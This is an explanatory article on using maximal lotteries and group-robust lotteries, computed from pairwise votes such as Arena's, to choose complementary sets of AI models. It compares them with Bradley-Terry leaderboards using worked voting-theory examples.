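# Lotteries over AI models: choosing a complementary set of models instead of one winner

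## Why one ranking of models can hide what different users need

A lottery over AI models assigns each model a probability of being chosen to answer a request, with the probabilities adding up to one. If model A has a probability of 0.7 and model B has 0.3, about seven in ten requests go to A at random and the rest go to B. A company can use these probabilities to split its traffic. A buyer who does not know what mix of users to expect can use them as a hedge, much as an investor spreads money over several stocks. An analyst can ignore the probabilities and use the list of models as a shortlist for closer testing.

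*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using people's votes between pairs of models to compute each model's probability in a lottery. The probabilities are chosen so that no group of users does much worse than it has to. The result is often a few complementary models instead of the single winner a leaderboard would name. This is useful because combining the votes into one ranking can hide differences in what users need.

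### Votes, margins and groups

Much of what people ask a language model for, such as advice or a piece of writing, has no single correct answer. Evaluators therefore collect pairwise comparisons, in which a person (or sometimes another AI model) sees two models' answers to the same prompt and votes for the better one. The best-known collector of these votes is Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that every major lab uses Arena's leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached 100 million dollars in annualised revenue.

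On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and two unnamed models answer it. After the visitor votes, the site reveals the names and draws two new models for the next response, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. A voter can pick one answer, declare a tie or mark both as bad. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking (Arena, *FAQ*). *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analyses Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. It drops the "both bad" votes and counts each tie as half a win for each model.

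To turn votes into a comparison of two models, take the votes for one, subtract the votes for the other and divide by the total. This is the margin, and it runs from −1 to 1. The win rate is the share of votes a model wins, which equals one half plus half the margin. A group is any labelled part of the voters or prompts. Here are some invented votes between models A and B:

| Group | Votes for A | Votes for B | Margin of A over B | Win rate of A |
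|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 160 | 40 | (160 − 40) / 200 = 0.6 | 80% |
| Polish prompts | 15 | 35 | (15 − 35) / 50 = −0.4 | 30% |
| All prompts pooled | 175 | 75 | (175 − 75) / 250 = 0.4 | 70% |

B's margins over A are A's margins over B with the sign reversed. A margin matrix is a table of these margins for every pair of models, and an analyst can make one for each group or one for all voters pooled. Khalaf and colleagues enter a zero for any pair that nobody compared, so a missing comparison looks the same as a tie.

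The pooled margin is an average weighted by each language's share of the votes. English prompts supply four fifths of them, so the margin is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (−0.4) = 0.4. Polish voters prefer B by more than two to one, but the bottom row doesn't show this. A's lead also depends a good deal on who happened to visit the site. With equal numbers of votes in both languages, the pooled margin would have been 0.1.

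### Fitting one score to each model

Fifty AI models make 1,225 pairs, too many for most readers to compare one by one. Arena summarizes the results with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that gives each AI model one strength score. The predicted chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their scores. Arena reports scores on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For a lead of d points, the predicted win rate is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), which gives 57% for 50 points and 64% for 100.

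Fitting means searching for the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. The computer starts with some set of scores, calculates how likely each vote would be under them, and adjusts the scores until no change makes the votes as a whole more likely. The leaderboard's code, which LMArena published as *Arena-Rank*, also reweights the votes so that models with fewer battles are treated fairly. Moondra and colleagues do this by dividing each vote's weight by how often that pair of models was compared, so that every pairing counts the same.

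When Bradley-Terry scores fit the votes as well as possible, each model's average predicted win rate equals its actual one. If a model had won more often than its score predicts, a higher score would fit better. It follows that, given full data on all pairs, the Bradley-Terry order is the order of average win rates against the pool of rivals. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) state this theorem for competing answers to a prompt in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, and the algebra carries over to competing models. Ranking by average win rate is Jean-Charles de Borda's eighteenth-century voting rule, and most of the oddities of Bradley-Terry rankings come from this averaging.

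Arena says it uses this method because it is well proven for pairwise data, quick to compute and easy to extend, for instance to correct for the style of an answer. The method can also rank two models that were never compared directly, by using their results against shared opponents. New arenas keep adopting it, including *DSArena* (2026), which fits a version of it to users' comparisons of data analyses by AI agents.

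The top scores on Arena are very close together. In the first week of September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the overall board with 1507 points (±5), followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 (±4), according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from the Chinese technology site IT之家. All of the top ten had at least 1492, so the leader's predicted win rate against the tenth model was about 52%. With gaps this small, the order depends partly on luck. *The Leaderboard Lottery*, which uses "lottery" in its everyday sense, reports simulations on benchmark data in which the top-ranked model was truly the best only 0 to 58% of the time, depending on the benchmark. More data would reduce this problem, but Bradley-Terry rankings have three other faults that remain even with unlimited votes.

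### What more votes cannot repair

Bradley-Terry assumes that quality is a single quantity. Lee and Chen (2025) state formally in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* that statistical models of this family presuppose a strict ranking of the items, with win probabilities consistent with it. Users' preferences may not fit such a ranking. Suppose three equal groups of users rank three models A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Bradley-Terry gives all three models the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is off by about 17 percentage points.

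Moondra and colleagues found that a single ranking fitted to all the Arena votes picks the winner with at least 70% confidence for only about a tenth of them. They also found that most decisive votes are canceled out by an opposite vote on the same two models (nearly two thirds according to their abstract, 72% according to their introduction). They interpret this as a clash between groups, but the count alone doesn't establish that. Even if all voters had identical tastes and were just inconsistent in their choices, 72% of the votes would cancel out on a pair where one model wins 64% of the time.

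Splitting the votes by language is more informative, because rankings fitted to one language or language family spread the models much further apart than rankings fitted to random sets of votes do. This result calls for some caution, since Moondra and colleagues included groups with as few as 50 votes, or about two appearances per model, and judged each ranking on the same votes they had fitted it to. Khalaf and colleagues measured how often two different language groups, drawn at random, disagree about which of two models is better. For the five most contested pairs on Arena, the groups disagreed 42 to 47% of the time, mostly with English on one side and languages such as Chinese, Polish or Russian on the other. Small groups can disagree by chance, so this rate probably overstates the real conflict. But chance is unlikely to explain all of it, because non-English groups markedly prefer Gemini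 2.0 Flash to Opus 4 Thinking, which is the stronger model overall.

A small election shows the other two faults. Of 100 voters, 60 rank three models A-B-C, 15 rank them B-C-A and 25 rank them C-B-A. The same 60 voters prefer A to B and A to C, so A is the Condorcet winner, a model that beats every other model in a pairwise majority vote. B loses to A but beats C by 75 to 25. The average win rates are 60% for A and 57.5% for B, so Bradley-Terry puts A first.

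Now the maker of C releases a near-copy of it, and every voter feels about the copy exactly as they do about C. A's average stays at 60%, but B's rises to 63.3% because B has gained a second opponent that it beats easily. B now ranks first, although no voter has changed their mind and A is still the Condorcet winner, the model that a majority prefers to each of the others.

The word "fault" makes it sound clearer than it is that A should win. Forty voters rank A last, and nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues point out that ranking by average win rate favours compromise candidates like B and penalises polarising ones like A. Someone concerned mainly about badly served users might well choose B. A maximal lottery would send every request to A, because the lottery must have at least an even chance against every rival on the pooled votes. It is much harder to defend a result that depends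 on how many versions of C its maker publishes.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines independence of clones, a term from voting theory, as the requirement that a ranking stay the same when someone adds redundant candidates. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that the standard Bradley-Terry fit is not robust to near-copies, even when the data reflect the voters' preferences exactly. Copies can also give an advantage even if all voters share one scale of quality, because each copy collects its own votes and so gets another chance at a lucky score, as Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. That advantage fades as votes accumulate, but at the time of their study a pair of models on Arena had typically met only tens to hundreds of times, and the first-ranked model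 beat the twentieth just 58% of the time.

### Two populations with identical votes

Dropping the scores and working directly from the pooled margin matrix removes the assumption of a single scale, but another limit remains. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an example of six models, a to f, and two possible populations of users.

| | Profile 1 | Profile 2 |
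|---|---|---|
| Users' rankings, best first | 60%: abcdef; 40%: fedcba | 10% each: abcfde, cbdfea, cdafbe, aebfdc, bedfac, adefcb, adefbc, bcefad, bcefda, acdfeb |
| Result for any pair | earlier letter wins 60–40 | earlier letter wins 60–40 |
| Bradley-Terry order | a, b, c, d, e, f | a, b, c, d, e, f |
| Users whose favourite is among the top three | 60% | 100% |

In Profile 1, a large faction wants the exact opposite of what the majority wants, while in Profile 2 tastes vary without any such faction. Yet in both profiles, voters split 60 to 40 on all fifteen pairs of models, and the average win rates are the same, falling from 60% for a and 56% for b to 40% for f.

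Suppose each user tries the top three models and keeps the one they like best. In Profile 2, every user finds their favourite, which is a for half of them, b for 30% and c for 20%. In Profile 1, the minority's best option among the top three is c, their fourth choice out of six. Replacing c with f would give everyone in Profile 1 their favourite, but in Profile 2 it would take away the favourite of 20% of users and add a model that every user ranks fourth.

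No list of three models gives everyone their favourite in both populations, because Profile 1 requires a and f while Profile 2 requires a, b and c. A rule that uses only the pooled margins must return the same list for both, so some users in at least one population won't get their favourite. Collecting more votes of the same kind will not help. This applies to Bradley-Terry and to maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery would choose only a for both populations.

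Knowing which votes come from similar users would help. If the minority in Profile 1 all wrote in Polish and the majority in English, separate margin matrices for each language would reveal the minority, with a margin of 1 for a over f among English prompts and −1 among Polish ones. If both groups were instead spread evenly over the two languages, splitting the votes by language would not reveal the minority, because each language would show the pooled margin of 0.2.

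Two votes from each user are enough to tell the populations in Profiles 1 and 2 apart without any label. In Profile 1, everyone who prefers f to a also prefers f to b, while in Profile 2, nobody who prefers f to a also prefers f to b. Haghtalab and colleagues build on this idea by asking each user for many comparisons to construct top-k lists that represent large factions.

The Arena data that Moondra and colleagues used do not identify voters, so analysts have to rely on labels such as the language or topic of a prompt. Khalaf and colleagues use prompt language for Arena and voters' self-reported ethnic group for HUMAINE, a second collection of votes. Their lotteries can protect only labeled groups, and a faction that cuts across the labels stays as hidden as the minority in Profile 1. For labeled groups, analysts can use the votes to work out not only which model wins on average but also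 which models should serve each group, in what proportions, and who would be worse off and by how much.

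## How pairwise votes become a maximal lottery

A maximal lottery is a mix of models that no single model or other mix can beat in a pairwise vote. An analyst computes it from one margin matrix, usually the one for all votes pooled. Such a mix exists for every set of votes, even when majorities run in a circle and every model loses to some other, as with the three groups of users who ranked A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B.

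### A game with margins as payoffs

The margins define a game between two players. Each player chooses a lottery over the same models and draws one model from it. The first player scores the margin of their model over the second player's, and the second player scores the negative of that margin. This is a symmetric zero-sum game, because both players have the same options and one player's gain is the other's loss. Game theorists call a lottery over the options a mixed strategy.

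Let pᵢ be the probability of model i in the first lottery, qⱼ the probability of model j in the second, and Mᵢⱼ the margin of i over j. The expected payoff is the sum of pᵢ Mᵢⱼ qⱼ over all pairs, or p·M·q for short, and the expected win rate of p against q is ½ + ½ p·M·q. A maximal lottery is a choice of p that makes the worst case as good as it can be:

max over p of (min over q of p·M·q)

This best worst case is always exactly 0, which is a win rate of 50%. No lottery can guarantee more, because the opponent can use the same lottery. Drawing A against B is then as likely as drawing B against A, so the two margins cancel. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some lottery reaches 0. Under the theorem, there is a number v such that the first player can secure at least v and the second can hold the first to at most v, which means securing at least −v for itself. Since both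 players have the same options, they can secure the same amount, so v = −v and v is 0.

To find the lottery, a computer doesn't need to check every possible mix q. The margin against a mix is a weighted average of the margins against its members, so a lottery that holds its own against each single model also does so against every mix. That leaves a linear program, a standard type of problem with a linear goal and linear constraints:

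- maximise v
- subject to p₁M₁ⱼ + p₂M₂ⱼ + … + pₘMₘⱼ ≥ v for every model j
- with p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ = 1 and no probability below 0

With 50 models, there are 51 unknowns and 50 inequalities about rivals, which an ordinary solver can handle easily. Since v is already known to be 0, the program can also fix it at that value and find any probabilities that satisfy the constraints.

*Rolling the Dice* (Brandt, 2017) gives an example with five voters. Two rank the options a-b-c, two rank them b-c-a and one ranks them c-a-b. Option a beats b by 3 to 2, b beats c by 4 to 1 and c beats a by 3 to 2, so the margins are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 of the vote. The only maximal lottery gives a 60%, b 20% and c 20%. Its expected margin is zero against each option: 0.2 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.2 against a, 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.6) against b, and 0.6 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.6 against c.

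In any cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. Here a gets the highest probability, although it beats b only narrowly, because b beats c so heavily that a small probability of b makes up for a's losses to c. A Bradley-Terry ranking of the same votes puts b first because b has the highest average win rate. But if every request went to b, its win rate against a would be 40%.

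### A jump at one half

Khalaf and colleagues use two invented groups of users, English speakers and Spanish speakers, to show how much the result can depend on who votes. The groups prefer the same model in two of the three pairs of models but different models in the third. Let s be the share of voters who are English speakers.

| Pair | Margin, English | Margin, Spanish | Margin, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
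| Model 1 over Model 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 2 over Model 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Model 1 over Model 3 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 × (2s − 1) |

If s is above one half, the last pooled margin is positive, so Model 1 beats both others and gets all the probability. If s is below one half, Model 3 beats Model 1 by 0.6 × (1 − 2s), and the majorities form a cycle. The three probabilities are then in the ratio 0.6 : 0.6 × (1 − 2s) : 0.6, by the rule for cycles. Dividing each term by the sum gives (1, 1 − 2s, 1) / (3 − 2s).

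| English share s | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 25% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

As s rises from 49% to 51%, half of the traffic moves between models. Below one half, a one-point change in s moves no model's probability by more than about one point. The jump occurs at exactly one half, where a majority flips. At that point Models 1 and 3 tie, and every split between them that gives Model 1 at least half is a maximal lottery.

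(The Spanish margins are larger than consistent voters could produce. If every voter ranked the three models, the win rates around a cycle could add up to at most 200%, and here they add up to 240%. This doesn't affect the lotteries, because multiplying all margins by the same positive number leaves them unchanged. Margins of one third would work just as well, and consistent voters could produce those.)

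Sampling noise in real data could easily cause such a jump. Reducing the English share from 51% to 49% lowers Model 1's win rate against Model 3 from 50.6% to 49.4%. With 100 votes on a pair, which is not unusual on Arena, the standard error of a win rate near one half is 5 percentage points.

The jump hardly affects the win rate on the pooled votes. If the English share slips to 49% and an analyst still sends everything to Model 1, the win rate against Model 3 is 49.4%, just short of the guaranteed 50%. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) proves more generally that if every payoff in the matrix is within a small amount of its true value, the resulting lottery falls short by no more than that amount. It also gives a three-player example in which the lottery jumps from a half-and-half split to a single winner.

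The jump greatly changes how the two groups fare. When Model 1 gets all the probability, Spanish speakers prefer Model 3 to it 80% of the time, so their win rate against Model 3 is 20%. Under the lottery for a 49% English share, their lowest win rate against any model is 35%. English speakers' lowest win rate falls from 50% to 35%. The two lotteries do almost equally well on the pooled votes. The robust lottery is based on choosing between them by how each group fares.

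### Which models get a share

The models that receive positive probability in some maximal lottery form the bipartisan set. Usually there is only one maximal lottery. It is always unique when an odd number of voters rank the options without ties, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) shows that cases with more than one are negligibly rare. The paper also cites simulations with up to 30 options in which the bipartisan set had fewer than four members on average.

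Khalaf and colleagues call the bipartisan set a natural "top tier". Their own example shows why it helps to read the set together with the lottery's probabilities. With 49% English speakers, the set contains all three models, including Model 2, which gets 1% of the requests and loses to Model 1 by four to one in both languages. Model 2 is included because it beats Model 3. With 51% English speakers, the set contains only Model 1.

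Maximal lotteries are Condorcet-consistent, meaning that a Condorcet winner gets all the probability. If Model 1 beats every other model, then any lottery that gives some probability to the others has a negative expected margin against Model 1, so it isn't maximal. Leaving ties aside, a maximal lottery gives all the probability to one model only if that model is a Condorcet winner.

Even when users disagree, a maximal lottery can include several models only if the pooled majorities form a cycle or tie. Brandl and colleagues report that most real political elections seem to have a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in pairwise majority votes. In simulations they cite, with 15 voters and a model of preferences common in political science, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50. Long leaderboards should therefore produce cycles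 more often than short ones, although AI users may differ from the simulated voters.

### Copies and merged electorates

Adding an exact copy of a model cannot shift probability between the other models. In the earlier election of 100 voters, a copy of C moved B ahead of A in the Bradley-Terry ranking, but the maximal lottery gives A all the probability with or without the copy. The same holds in an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, where three agents beat each other in a cycle and each gets one third of the probability. When a copy of the third agent is added, the first two keep one third each, and the third agent and its copy share the remaining third.

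An exact copy must have the same margin as the original against every other model. Two real versions of a model will differ at least slightly, and near a tie a slight difference can cause a jump like the one at 50% English speakers.

Maximal lotteries satisfy population consistency, meaning that if a lottery is maximal for English voters and also for Spanish voters, it is maximal for the two groups together. The linear program requires a maximal lottery to have a margin of at least 0 against every rival. The lottery's pooled margin against each rival is a weighted average of its margins in the two groups, so it is also at least 0.

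That argument depends on each group having the same weight for every pair of models. This holds in an election where everyone ranks all the candidates, but it may not hold on a website where different people vote on different pairs. Suppose two groups have the same cycle of three models, one with margins of 0.6 and the other with margins of 0.2. Either group's votes alone would give each model a probability of one third. If the first group supplies three quarters of the votes on one pair and one quarter on the other two, the pooled margins are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, and the probabilities become roughly 45%, 27% and 27%. An analyst can avoid this by computing a matrix for each group, then averaging the matrices with fixed weights.

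Brandl and colleagues prove that, under some mild technical conditions, no deterministic voting rule can be both population-consistent and immune to copies. They also prove that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies population consistency and a stricter version of immunity to copies, called composition consistency. Composition consistency also requires copies to divide their joint probability in the proportions they would get if they were the only candidates. For instance, if most voters prefer the original to its copy, the copy gets zero probability.

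Their proof treated the electorate as fractions of voters. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends it to a finite number of individual voters and shows that the uniqueness result needs an unlimited supply of possible candidates. With a fixed finite supply, even a large one, other rules can have both properties and still differ from maximal lotteries for some electorates. The theorem is a reason to choose maximal lotteries only for someone who wants both properties. Someone who doesn't mind how results change when groups merge can use a rule such as ranked pairs, which elects Condorcet winners, resists copies and normally names one winner.

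### From voting theory to AI evaluation

Germain Kreweras described a version of the maximal lottery in 1965, and Fishburn developed the idea independently and in more detail in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons* (1984). Fishburn showed that the procedure always picks a majority favourite if there is one, and never picks a Pareto dominated option, which roughly means one that is worse for everyone than some other option. Gilbert Laffond, Jean-François Laslier and Michel Le Breton introduced the bipartisan set in 1993. Political scientists, mathematicians and computer scientists arrived at similar rules between 1992 and 2010.

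These versions don't all use the same payoffs. Kreweras and the 1993 paper counted only which option won each pair, so a 51% majority weighed as much as a unanimous one. In Brandt's five-voter example, this gives each option a probability of one third, while using the margins of victory gives 60%, 20% and 20%. Fishburn's definition allowed both kinds of payoff.

Balduzzi and colleagues, then at DeepMind, introduced a closely related method, Nash averaging, to AI evaluation. They compared game-playing programs using log-odds as payoffs (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). Log-odds give more weight to lopsided results than margins do. In the five-voter example, this gives a lottery of about 63%, 18% and 18%. If several lotteries are optimal, Nash averaging picks the most evenly spread one. It scores each program by its expected log-odds against the chosen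 lottery. The programs in the lottery all score 0, and no program scores higher.

Balduzzi and colleagues also set up a game in which one player picks a mix of programs and the other picks the mix of tasks that is hardest for them. When they applied this method to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games, humans ranked level with the best programs. They concluded that earlier reports of better-than-human play reflected a collection of games that suited the programs. They also warned that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to care about tasks that get no weight in the equilibrium.

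*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) made that complaint more specific. In Nash averaging, an opponent chooses the tasks, so the ratings can depend on only a handful of them. The method also needs scores that are comparable across tasks, and its results can change a lot when someone adds or removes a program. The paper instead treats each task as a voter that ranks the programs. The evaluator decides how much each task counts, and scores such as race times and exam marks don't need to be converted to a common scale.

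Lanctot and colleagues compared nine voting methods and recommended maximal lotteries, the only one they list as Condorcet-consistent, immune to copies and population-consistent. To get a ranking as well, they compute a maximal lottery, put its members in the top tier, remove them and repeat with the rest. Like the lottery, this ranking changes abruptly in the example with English and Spanish speakers. It orders the models 1, 2, 3 when English speakers make up 51% of voters, but puts all three in a single tier when English speakers make up 49%.

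### Outvoted users

The 50% win rate is guaranteed only across all voters taken together, so some voters can still lose every time. In the 100-voter election, for instance, A gets every request although 40 voters rank it last.

With only two models, a maximal lottery is the same as majority voting, so a model with 51% of the votes gets 100% of the traffic. One alternative gives each model a probability equal to the share of users who like it best, which is the same as picking a user at random and following that user's choice. In the 100-voter election, this gives A 60%, B 15% and C 25%. Brandt says this avoids the "tyranny of the majority" because a minority has some chance of getting what it wants.

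However, the proportional lottery can satisfy fewer voters on average than majority rule. If two of three voters prefer a to b, majority rule satisfies two thirds of them. The proportional lottery satisfies each of the two with probability 2/3 and the third with probability 1/3, an average of 5/9. It also sometimes picks an option that most people reject. And it requires knowing people's favourites, which pooled margins don't reveal. The two populations in the previous section had identical margins but different favourites.

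### Strength of preference

A vote doesn't record how strongly the voter prefers one model to the other. Suppose 60% of users find model A very slightly better than B, while the other 40% find B useful and A useless. If everyone votes for the model they prefer, A wins by 60 to 40 and gets every request, even though users would on average be much better off with B.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, work out how bad this can get. They give each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each model, which measures how much the model is worth to that user. Users vote with some randomness, choosing model x over model y with probability σ(β × (utility of x − utility of y)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)). A higher β means that people vote more reliably for what they prefer. Each user's votes follow a separate Bradley-Terry model, so users need not agree. Votes carry some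 information about how strongly users prefer one model to another, because people who care little vote almost at random.

Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the highest average utility that any model could provide, divided by the average utility that the voting rule achieves, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. With unlimited votes, the distortion of maximal lotteries is exactly

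(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

| β | Chance of voting for the better model when the utilities are 1 and 0 | Distortion of maximal lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The proof uses the fact that σ is steepest at 0, where its slope is ¼, and flattens as differences grow. Its average slope from 0 to β is ℓ = (σ(β) − ½) / β. Gölz and colleagues show that the win rate of x over y, minus one half, is at most β × (¼ × average utility of x − ℓ × average utility of y). Let x be the maximal lottery and y the model with the highest average utility. The lottery wins at least half the time against every rival, so the expression in brackets cannot be negative. The highest average utility is therefore at most ¼ / ℓ times the lottery's, and ¼ / ℓ is the formula above.

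In a worst case with β = 5, just under a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from model a and 0 from every other model. The remaining users get 0 from a and 0.1 from every other model. The minority votes for a almost every time, while the majority votes against it only 62% of the time. As a result, a wins about half its comparisons, and the votes don't distinguish it from the other models. Yet a's average utility is about 0.2, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

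If each user supplies only one comparison, no voting rule can detect patterns across a user's votes. Gölz and colleagues prove that, in this case, every rule has at least as much distortion as maximal lotteries when there are many models. With two or more comparisons per user, a rule could use those patterns and might do better. The limit still applies to any rule that gives little probability to a model that loses to all others, including maximal lotteries and Bradley-Terry rankings.

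Choosing the top model of a Bradley-Terry ranking gives worse distortion. For large β the distortion is at least about β, twice that of maximal lotteries, and the best upper limit Gölz and colleagues prove is the square of the formula above. If some pairs of models meet much more often than others, the distortion of the Bradley-Terry winner can grow without limit, even for a fixed β. They find this worrying for Arena, which shows new and highly ranked models more often. The result for maximal lotteries holds however the pairs are chosen, as long as every pair is compared sometimes.

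So the objection about strength of preference is correct, but it applies at least as much to the method that leaderboards use now. The strength of the guarantee depends on β, which nobody can determine from a leaderboard. If people vote reliably even when they hardly care, β is large and the guarantee is weak, as in the example of the 60% with a very slight preference. Average utility also doesn't measure how utility is distributed, so a rule can score well on it while one group of users gets almost nothing.

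## How a robust lottery protects the worst-served group

A maximal lottery can leave a minority losing every comparison, so Khalaf and colleagues compute their robust lottery from a separate margin matrix for each group. It is the mix of models whose lowest expected win rate, across all rivals and a range of possible group sizes, is as high as possible.

### Group weights and the radius

Each group has a weight, its share of the voters, and the weights add up to one. For any choice of weights, the pooled margin matrix is the weighted average of the groups' matrices. The analyst decides which weights to allow, and the robust lottery p then solves

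max over p of (min over allowed weights w and rivals j of the expected margin of p against j)

A robust lottery can be treated as a player in a game against an opponent who sees its probabilities and then chooses both the crowd and the rival. Against a maximal lottery, the opponent can choose only the rival. The robust lottery's guarantee is one half plus half the value of its game and, like a maximal lottery's, cannot exceed 50%.

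To set the allowed weights, Khalaf and colleagues start from reference weights, such as each group's share of the votes collected, and choose a radius, which is the largest share of voter weight that the opponent may move between groups. Formally, half the sum of the absolute changes in the weights must not exceed the radius. Suppose the reference is 70% English and 10% each Polish, Russian and Chinese. A radius of 0.1 then allows 60% English and 20% Polish, or 80% English and no Chinese. A radius of 0 allows only the reference weights, which gives the maximal lottery again. A radius of 1 allows any mix, including a crowd of only one group.

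### The English-Spanish example at radius 1

At radius 1, the opponent does best by putting all the weight on one group, since an average is never lower than its lowest member. The program therefore needs just one constraint for each combination of group and rival:

- maximise v
- subject to p₁M⁽ᵏ⁾₁ⱼ + p₂M⁽ᵏ⁾₂ⱼ + … + pₘM⁽ᵏ⁾ₘⱼ ≥ v for every group k and every model j
- with p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ = 1 and no probability below 0

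Here M⁽ᵏ⁾ is the margin matrix of group k. Four groups and 23 models give 92 constraints, which is still a small problem for a solver.

The example with English and Spanish speakers is small enough to solve by hand. Both groups prefer Model 1 to Model 2 and Model 2 to Model 3 by a margin of 0.6, but English speakers prefer Model 1 to Model 3 while Spanish speakers prefer Model 3 to Model 1. Two of the six constraints decide the answer:

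- Against Model 1 among English speakers, Models 2 and 3 each have a margin of −0.6. The lottery's margin is −0.6 × (1 − p₁), which improves as Model 1 gets more probability.
- Against Model 3 among Spanish speakers, the margin is 0.6 × (p₂ − p₁), which gets worse as Model 1 gets more probability.

The second margin is highest when Model 2 gets all the probability that Model 1 doesn't, when it equals 0.6 × (1 − 2p₁). Setting the two margins equal gives p₁ = 2/3, so the robust lottery is (2/3, 1/3, 0). Its worst-case margin is −0.2, which gives a guarantee of 40%.

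| Probabilities of Models 1, 2, 3 | Lowest win rate, English | Lowest win rate, Spanish | Guarantee at radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The first row is the English speakers' maximal lottery, and the second is the Spanish speakers'. No lottery is maximal for both groups, so the guarantee at radius 1 stays below 50%.

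### What "complementary" means in a lottery

Model 2 seems an odd choice for a third of the probability, because it loses to Model 1 by four to one in both languages. Model 3 gets none, even though Spanish speakers prefer it to Model 1.

Model 1's weak spot is its margin of −0.6 against Model 3 among Spanish speakers. Moving ten percentage points of probability from Model 1 to Model 3 would raise the lottery's margin there by 0.06, because Model 3 ties with itself. Moving them to Model 2 instead would raise it by 0.12, because Spanish speakers prefer Model 2 to Model 3. Either change would lower the lottery's margin against Model 1 among English speakers by 0.06, so Model 2 gives twice as much protection for the same loss.

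The conference summary by Khalaf and colleagues describes the output of their method as "a small set of complementary models". As the example shows, one model complements another in a lottery if it does well against the rivals, and in the groups, where the other does badly. It doesn't have to be anyone's favourite. It also doesn't have to answer correctly the prompts that the other model gets wrong, since votes between models don't record whether an answer was right.

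A solver can also report the opponent's best mix of groups and rivals, which gives an exact test of the lottery's guarantee. In the example, the opponent picks Model 1 among English speakers two thirds of the time and Model 3 among Spanish speakers one third of the time. Against this mix, Models 1 and 2 each have an expected margin of −0.2, and Model 3 has −0.4. Every member of a robust lottery ties for the highest expected margin against the opponent's mix. Since no model exceeds −0.2, no lottery can either, which proves that 40% is the best possible guarantee. A newly released model can raise the guarantee only if its expected margin against this mix is above −0.2.

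The guarantee protects users only in a narrow sense. The robust lottery loses to Model 1 by 60 to 40 in both languages, so if a company replaced Model 1 with the lottery, most Spanish speakers would want Model 1 back. But no rival would beat their new service by more than 60 to 40, whereas Model 3 beat Model 1 by 80 to 20 among Spanish speakers.

A group's lowest win rate is a poor measure of how well a lottery serves it when the group's preferences form a cycle. With margins of one third, which consistent voters could produce, the Spanish speakers could be three equal camps that rank the models 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. Every lottery would then give Spanish speakers their favourite model a third of the time on average, and their least favourite a third of the time. The robust lottery would raise their lowest win rate from 33% to 44% without giving them models they rank higher, while English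 speakers would more often get a model they like less than Model 1.

### Two factions with opposite tastes

The criterion is easier to defend in Profile 1, a population from Haghtalab and colleagues. In this profile, 60% of users rank six models from a to f, and 40% rank them from f to a. If labels separate the two factions, each faction's margin matrix contains only 1 and −1 off the diagonal. Sending every request to a gives the minority a 0% win rate against f. At radius 1, the robust lottery splits requests equally between a and f, which raises the guaranteed win rate from 0% to 25%.

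No lottery does better, which follows from taking each faction's favourite as the rival. Among the majority, every draw other than a loses to a, so the win rate against a is half the probability of drawing a. Among the minority, the win rate against f is half the probability of drawing f. The two probabilities add up to at most one, so the lower one is at most one half, and the lower win rate is at most one quarter.

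If every request went to c, the majority would get its third choice and the minority its fourth. But everyone in the majority prefers a to c, and everyone in the minority prefers f to c, so c on its own has a guarantee of 0%, even if users like it nearly as much as their favourite. The half-and-half lottery gives users their favourite model on half of their requests and their least favourite on the other half. Someone who mainly wants to avoid terrible answers could reasonably choose c, but a robust lottery here gives no probability to c or the other models in the middle.

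### Radii between 0 and 1

For a radius below 1, the opponent looks at the lottery's margin against one rival in each group. To make the average as low as possible, the opponent moves weight from the group with the highest margin to the group with the lowest. As long as the radius is no larger than the smallest group's share, the result is

average margin − radius × (highest group margin − lowest group margin)

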